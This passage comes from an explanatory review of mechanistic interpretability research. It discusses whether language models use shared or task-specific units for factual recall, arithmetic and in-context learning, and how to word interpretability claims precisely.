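- Removing the units makes the model fail on this fact in this task.
- Restoring their activations recovers the answer after the researchers replace the subject, such as "France", with meaningless letters.
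- Neither intervention affects the same fact in other tasks or other facts in the same task.
- The mask contains as few units as possible.

The researchers dropped sentence completion from this test and added two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given landmark. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing a mask lowered accuracy on its own fact and task by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the activations recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy. The researchers measured these effects with new wordings of the questions and found a similar pattern in three other models.

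A fact's masks for different tasks were required to have no units in common. Without that rule, the average overlap was still only 0.05 for neurons, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. But the training penalised units that mattered to other tasks, so the low overlap does not show that tasks share few units overall. A search like this can find task-specific units, but it will miss many of the shared ones.

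*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides evidence that shared units exist. It describes early-layer neurons that respond to one person or place across aliases, misspellings and languages. Suppressing these neurons impairs the model's recall of facts about that entity specifically. A neuron that every question about France depends on would be a poor choice for Elhelo and colleagues' masks, because removing it would harm several tasks.

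Elhelo and colleagues also argue against a common store that each task reads through its own units. Removing part of the store should harm a fact in every task, and removing a task's reading units should harm every fact in that task. They saw neither. But their masks may do a little of both. Say that the model answers correctly when its signal is above 4, with 3 coming from the store and 3 from the task's reading units. A mask that removes 1 from each has these effects:

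| Question | Store | Reading units | Total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France's capital, open question | 2 | 2 | 4 | Fails |
| France's capital, another task | 2 | 3 | 5 | Correct |
| Another country's capital, open question | 3 | 2 | 5 | Correct |

Only the target task fails, even though every task uses the same store. This explains the removal results more easily than it explains the recovery of answers from damaged prompts. A test would be to remove the masks for two of France's tasks at once and then try a third. The third task should be unharmed if each task has its own store, but in this example it would fail because the shared store would have lost 2.

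Several interchangeable routes to the same fact could also lower the overlap, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for copying. They can't be the whole explanation, because removing one of several complete routes should do little harm, and the masks often did a lot of harm. Elhelo and colleagues suggest looking for other sets of units for the same fact in the same task, to find out how much the overlap varies when the task stays the same.

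They also tested the model when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. In Gemma 2 9B, removing a task's own mask for facts about landmarks lowered accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by 12–30% when it reasoned first. For each fact, they then removed whichever other task's mask lowered accuracy most. Accuracy fell by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% for answers with reasoning. Written reasoning thus seems to use routes from several tasks, perhaps because the model first states the fact in a sentence and then uses that sentence to choose an option.

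### A fact the model knows but cannot reach

A model can learn a fact and still fail to recall it in one format. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, using invented countries and capitals. They trained one copy of the small model Pythia-410M on practice facts in five forms, and another copy on the same facts as plain statements only. Both copies then learned 1,000 new facts from statements such as "The capital of X is Y".

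Both copies completed new statements almost perfectly. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the copy with varied practice was right 97.7% of the time and the other was never right. But the copy without varied practice had still learned the facts. When Jang and colleagues replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from the statement form, its accuracy rose from 0 to 96.3%. A state from a statement about a different country worked nearly as well (95.1%), as did one from a statement about a currency (94.6%). The replacement therefore put the model in a state from which it could retrieve what it had learned, rather than supplying the capital itself.

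This is good evidence that different forms of a question can depend on one stored fact. It doesn't show whether the same is true of Elhelo and colleagues' models, which learned real facts from ordinary text. Jang and colleagues changed only the wording of the request, whereas asking a model to choose an option or judge a statement also changes the task. The effect also varies between models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, even the copy without varied practice answered the list form correctly 60.3% of the time.

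### Why arithmetic and facts might differ

The contrast may come partly from the methods. Naganna and colleagues kept only neurons that all three formats had in common, while Elhelo and colleagues penalised units that mattered elsewhere. If a model contains both shared and task-specific units, the first method will find the shared ones and the second the specific ones. Training task-specific masks for sums and looking for common neurons in factual recall would test this, but neither team did so.

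The studies also differed in that every arithmetic format asked the model to produce a result, while some of the factual tasks asked it to choose or judge. Arithmetic may show a similar split between producing and judging answers. De Varda and colleagues cite Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025), who studied how models compute sums correctly but fail to check them. Two factual tasks that both require producing the answer can share a good deal. In Gemma 2 27B, restoring the units for filling in a country's language recovered 45% of the lost accuracy on open questions, while other transfers between tasks recovered at most 17%.

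The shared neurons may also act at different stages in arithmetic and factual recall. In arithmetic, a model could read each format differently and then use common neurons near the end to do the calculation. In factual recall, it could use common neurons near the beginning to recognise the country and then retrieve the answer differently for each task. This fits the evidence, but none of these studies traced both processes through the same model.

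Another untested explanation is that rules and facts require different kinds of learning. A method for adding works on numbers the model has never seen, so training favours reusing it, whereas each capital has to be memorised individually, perhaps from text that mostly states it in one form. Jang and colleagues' results support part of this account, since practice with varied requests carried over to new facts. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) also notes that models recall facts better after training on statements and questions together than after training on one and then the other. Neither study compared facts with arithmetic. A direct test would teach one model invented facts and an invented operation, using the same mixture of formats for both, and then compare how many units the formats share in each case.

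## Choosing between a general and a domain-specific explanation

A model can contain both shared and task-specific units, so researchers often have to choose which kind of explanation to give. A general explanation covers more cases with fewer parts but usually explains each case less fully, while a domain-specific explanation fits its domain closely but may fail on a variant of it.

### One circuit or four

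Suppose a researcher has studied four variants of a task and can describe the model in two ways. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Explanation | Connections | Performance recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One shared circuit | 100 | 80% on each of the four variants |
| Four separate circuits | 60 each | 95% on a circuit's own variant, 50% on the other three |

The four circuits contain 240 different connections only if they have none in common. If all four share 40 connections and each adds 20 of its own, the total is 40 + 4 × 20 = 120, only slightly more than in the shared circuit. The best description might then be a core of 40 connections with four small additions.

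Using the separate circuits also requires a rule for choosing which one to apply to each input. If the rule picks the right circuit with probability q, the average recovery is 95q + 50(1 − q) percent, which exceeds 80% only when q is above two thirds. Choosing among the four circuits at random gives about 61%.

A fifth variant that played no part in finding the circuits is a better test. If the shared circuit recovers 78% on it, the circuit probably captures something the variants have in common. If it recovers only 50%, it may be a compromise among the four variants the researcher studied. If the shared circuit recovers 78% on new variants, the separate circuits recover 50% on them, and the rule makes no mistakes on the old ones, the shared circuit is the better description once more than about 35% of inputs come from new variants.

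The choice also depends on what the explanation is for:

- **Predicting.** The separate circuits are better for predicting errors on familiar variants, because they leave 5% of performance unexplained instead of 20%. The shared circuit is better for predicting what happens on a new variant, provided it passed the test on the fifth.
- **Editing.** The table shows what each circuit can do alone, so a developer would still need to test what happens without it. Removing one variant's whole circuit could harm the others through the 40 common connections, and it would be safer to target the 20 exclusive ones. To remove the ability everywhere, the shared circuit is a natural starting point, but other routes may survive.
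- **Monitoring.** A monitor will meet inputs that nobody planned for, which favours the shared circuit. A developer could also run the specific circuits on familiar variants and use the shared one for everything else.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these uses require different degrees of precision. A monitor that sorts inputs into two classes needs only a representation in which a straight boundary separates the classes. Steering requires the right group of dimensions for a concept, and editing a fact requires the individual element that carries it. If so, a direction that is precise enough for monitoring may not be precise enough for editing. Joshi and colleagues leave open how much precision steering and editing need in practice.

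### Measuring the trade-off

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, measured this trade-off in GPT-2 small. They trained the model to add three numbers and proposed several hypotheses about its middle layers, such as that a layer holds the sum of the first two numbers. They tested this hypothesis by replacing the supposed partial sum with the one from another input and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

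Faithfulness here means the share of a hypothesis's predictions that are correct, which differs from the faithfulness of a circuit. A hypothesis's strength is the share of inputs for which it includes a claim about the intermediate steps. The hypothesis that the model somehow computes the total is perfectly faithful but has no strength, because it includes no claim about those steps.

No single hypothesis about a partial sum was fully accurate in the middle layers, so Pîslar and colleagues assigned different inputs to different hypotheses. They did the same for a logic task with 64 possible inputs. Some pairs of hypotheses covered 75% or 88% of these inputs without a wrong prediction, while single hypotheses covered at most about half. When the researchers required only 80% of predictions to be correct, single hypotheses covered every input, so combining them gave no advantage. Whether a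 model needs one explanation or several can therefore depend on how much error the researcher accepts.

Combining hypotheses was almost certain to improve coverage, because the algorithm assigned inputs to hypotheses after checking which predictions succeeded. The result is also only a list of inputs until someone can say what the inputs assigned to each hypothesis have in common.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show how to identify the inputs on which an explanation holds. They trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a site in layer 7 that seemed to carry the final answer. Swapping activations there between inputs gave the predicted result 78% of the time. They then grouped the inputs whose activations could replace each other. In one group, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the answer was just C, and a signal for C alone could pass as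 the final answer. A classifier could predict which group a new input belonged to, so the grouping held beyond the original sample. This gives a partial explanation with known limits, and a researcher can then look for a second explanation for the remaining inputs.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that the parts of a network with the largest effect on a task usually aren't the ones that work the same way in every format.

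They studied in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. For example, given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", it should answer "dirty". Earlier researchers had shown that adding up the outputs of a few attention heads gives a function vector, which can make a model perform the task in another prompt. Because these vectors work in many contexts, researchers often assume they represent the underlying concept, such as "antonym".

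Opiełka and colleagues tested seven concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes, translation, past tenses and plurals. Each appeared in three formats, namely open questions in English, open questions in another language (French or Spanish), and multiple choice in English. With 50 prompts per combination, this gave 1,050 prompts, which they ran on four Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They selected heads in two ways:

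1. For function vectors, they used activation patching. They scrambled the examples in a prompt ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean →"), so that the relation was no longer visible. They then inserted a head's average activation from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of "dirty" rose. The heads with the largest average effect across all datasets form the function vector.
2. For concept vectors, they measured how similar a head's outputs were for every pair of prompts. They correlated these similarities with a table that contains 1 if two prompts share a concept and 0 if they don't, regardless of format. The heads with the highest correlations form the concept vector.

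The two methods select different heads. The last column gives the number of shared heads expected by chance.

| Model | Heads in model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Chance, top 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

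Opiełka and colleagues describe the two sets of heads as largely distinct, which is true of the strongest heads. But the top 100 heads in each set overlap three to seven times as much as expected by chance, so the two roles are not independent. Some of this excess may arise because both kinds of head are concentrated in similar layers.

Function vectors also cluster by format. In Llama-3.1-70B, their average cosine similarity within a format type was 0.90. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles between open questions and multiple choice. Concept vectors clustered mainly by concept but kept some information about format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a format type. The clustering by concept is partly by design, since the researchers chose the attention heads behind these vectors for grouping the same prompts by concept.

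Three heads were among the ten most effective in all three formats. Even these heads' outputs for the same concept were nearly at right angles between open questions and multiple choice, so a head can matter in both formats but produce a different signal in each.

### Steering within and outside the original format

Steering is a more independent test of concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one concept, such as antonyms, followed by two English–French translations and a new word. The model normally translated the new word. For "salty", Llama-3.1-70B gave the start of the French word "salé" a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The researchers then tried to steer the model back to the first concept. The table shows which continuation's probability rose most with each antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

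| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of "sucré" +31 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice in English | An opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector works best when its source has the same format as the new prompt. Otherwise it also carries over parts of the old format, including the bracket before the letter of a multiple-choice answer. The concept vector steers the model toward the English antonym each time. Across concepts and models, function vectors generally had larger effects within the original format, and concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects outside it. The "salty" example may make both methods look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers tuned the steering strength on antonym prompts.

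Concept vectors hardly worked when the prompt contained no examples of the task, so they seem to strengthen a concept already present but can't start the task on their own. In a prompt with Spanish antonyms, a concept vector from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, so it doesn't simply insert English words.

### Why the most effective parts need not be the most general

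A head that acts directly on the output has to favour the right answer for the current prompt, which might be "sweet" in English, "sucré" in French or a letter in multiple choice. A head that does this well will often carry information about the format. A head that represents only "antonym" depends on other parts of the model to turn the concept into an answer, so its own effect can be small even if the concept is important.

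Averaging effects across formats can also favour specialised heads. Suppose one head raises the probability of the right answer by 30 percentage points in English and not at all in the other two formats, while another raises it by 5 points in all three. The averages are 10 and 5 points, so the specialised head ranks higher. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related problem, which is that using more varied datasets did not help activation patching find the heads with format-independent information.

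Opiełka and colleagues tested whether patching between formats would favour more general heads. They copied activations from open questions into multiple-choice prompts and vice versa, and also between languages. In all six combinations, the five most effective heads included one to four of the original function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. However, the largest effect on multiple-choice prompts was only 0.01 to 0.02, so the rankings for those prompts are weak evidence.

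It is unclear whether the model uses the concept heads in ordinary prompts. These heads may detect the task and pass that information to the function heads, or they may be a backup that matters only when something else fails. If they are a backup, a general explanation based on concept vectors would describe what the model represents, but not how it usually produces its answers.

### When a finding carries over to another model

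An explanation can also be general across models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that researchers study a few models but often want to draw conclusions about language models in general. The number of an attention head is no help, because head 5 in one model has no reason to match head 5 in another, even if both have the same architecture and training data. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in two models can correspond:

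| Axis | What the models have in common |
| --- | --- |
| Functional | Some part of each model does the same job |
| Developmental | The mechanism appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It occupies a similar layer or relative depth |
| Relational | It interacts with other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | It corresponds to a similar region or structure in the space of weights or activations |

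Induction heads are similar across models in several ways. They appear at similar stages of training and similar relative depths in models of many sizes, and they work with heads that attend to the previous token. Trott suggests looking for other mechanisms that, like induction, operate directly on sequences of tokens and clearly help predict the next one.

The case study looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each size, Trott used nine versions trained from different random starting points, and measured attention on ten stories at 16 stages of training. The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention to the previous token. Larger models developed these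 heads slightly earlier and more strongly.

The heads' position was less predictable. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. A claim about when they appear would therefore carry over better than a claim about where. But all the models had the same training data and similar architectures, so the result doesn't show that the timing would hold for another model family.

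Trott considers functional correspondence probably the only strictly necessary axis, with the others adding confidence and detail. But Trott acknowledges that the case study didn't test functional correspondence, because it recorded where the heads attend and not what they contribute. This matters because Xu found that removing heads with the same attention pattern can ruin performance in one model and improve it in another.

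Whether two mechanisms do the same job also depends on the level of description. For example, two models may each have an attention head that copies an earlier word, but only one of those heads may specifically copy the name of the person who receives a gift. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalizes this point. A circuit can have several faithful interpretations at different levels of abstraction, including the trivial one in which the circuit is its own description. Anyone who claims that two models share a mechanism therefore needs to state the level of comparison.

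### Is reuse a failure or a finding?

When the same parts turn up in many tasks, some researchers conclude that they have failed to isolate the mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* argues that circuits made of whole components are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task. It considers neuron circuits too fine-grained to describe a task in general, because few neurons recur between examples. Anyone who wants to edit one ability or make a targeted safety intervention needs to find parts specific to it, and a circuit that appears in every task doesn't identify any.

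Merullo and colleagues focus on explaining reuse. They argue that in the worst case, a model would handle every task in its own way, and having a circuit for each task would be no more useful than having the full model. Their results raise the hope that a fairly small number of general building blocks could explain much of what models do.

Reuse may also help explain why models can handle new problems. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) measured how consistently a model uses the same circuit across subtasks, and found that this consistency predicted whether the model generalised to longer inputs, different structures and new combinations. The tasks included evaluating Boolean expressions. De Varda and colleagues found a similar association for number words. Neither result shows that sharing a circuit causes the better performance.

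The two attitudes suit different aims, but reuse counts as an explanation only if it predicts something. We can't predict which tasks a model will solve from an attention sink that appears in every circuit. The link between inhibition and mover heads is more useful, because Merullo and colleagues used what they knew about it from a task with names to predict how an intervention would affect a task with colours. Success on one pair of tasks is only weak evidence about the next pair. Li and colleagues, who tested their yes/no heads on a second task, advise against assuming that a mechanism will or won't be reused in a new setting.

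### How to word a claim

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method justified. In a typical case, a probe can read a property from a model's activations, and the paper describes the model as "encoding" that property. In another, researchers intervene on one set of units and call it "the circuit" for a task, even though nobody has ruled out other circuits.

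The figure of one half is rough. An AI model made the main classifications with human oversight, and when seven models repeated the task with fixed instructions, their estimates ranged from 34% to 66%. The guidelines are also inconsistent, because "encodes" counts as a strong claim about mechanism in the coding scheme but as a claim about association in the checklist for authors.

Joshi and colleagues' checklist is still useful. They ask authors to state what they measured, what kind of evidence it provides, which alternative explanations remain and where the claim stops applying. For claims about specific or shared mechanisms, a good rule is to name the unit, the domains tested, the comparison domains and the kind of evidence.

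For example, "language models have reasoning neurons" leaves out nearly all of this. Han and colleagues' results support a more precise statement:

In six language models, researchers used one formal-reasoning task to select 0.1% of neurons, then replaced those neurons' activations with activations from a different input. Accuracy on other formal-reasoning tasks fell by an average of 32.0 points, compared with 1.9 points when the neurons were selected using language, physical or social tasks.

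The comparison in the last sentence is what makes this a claim about causal selectivity.
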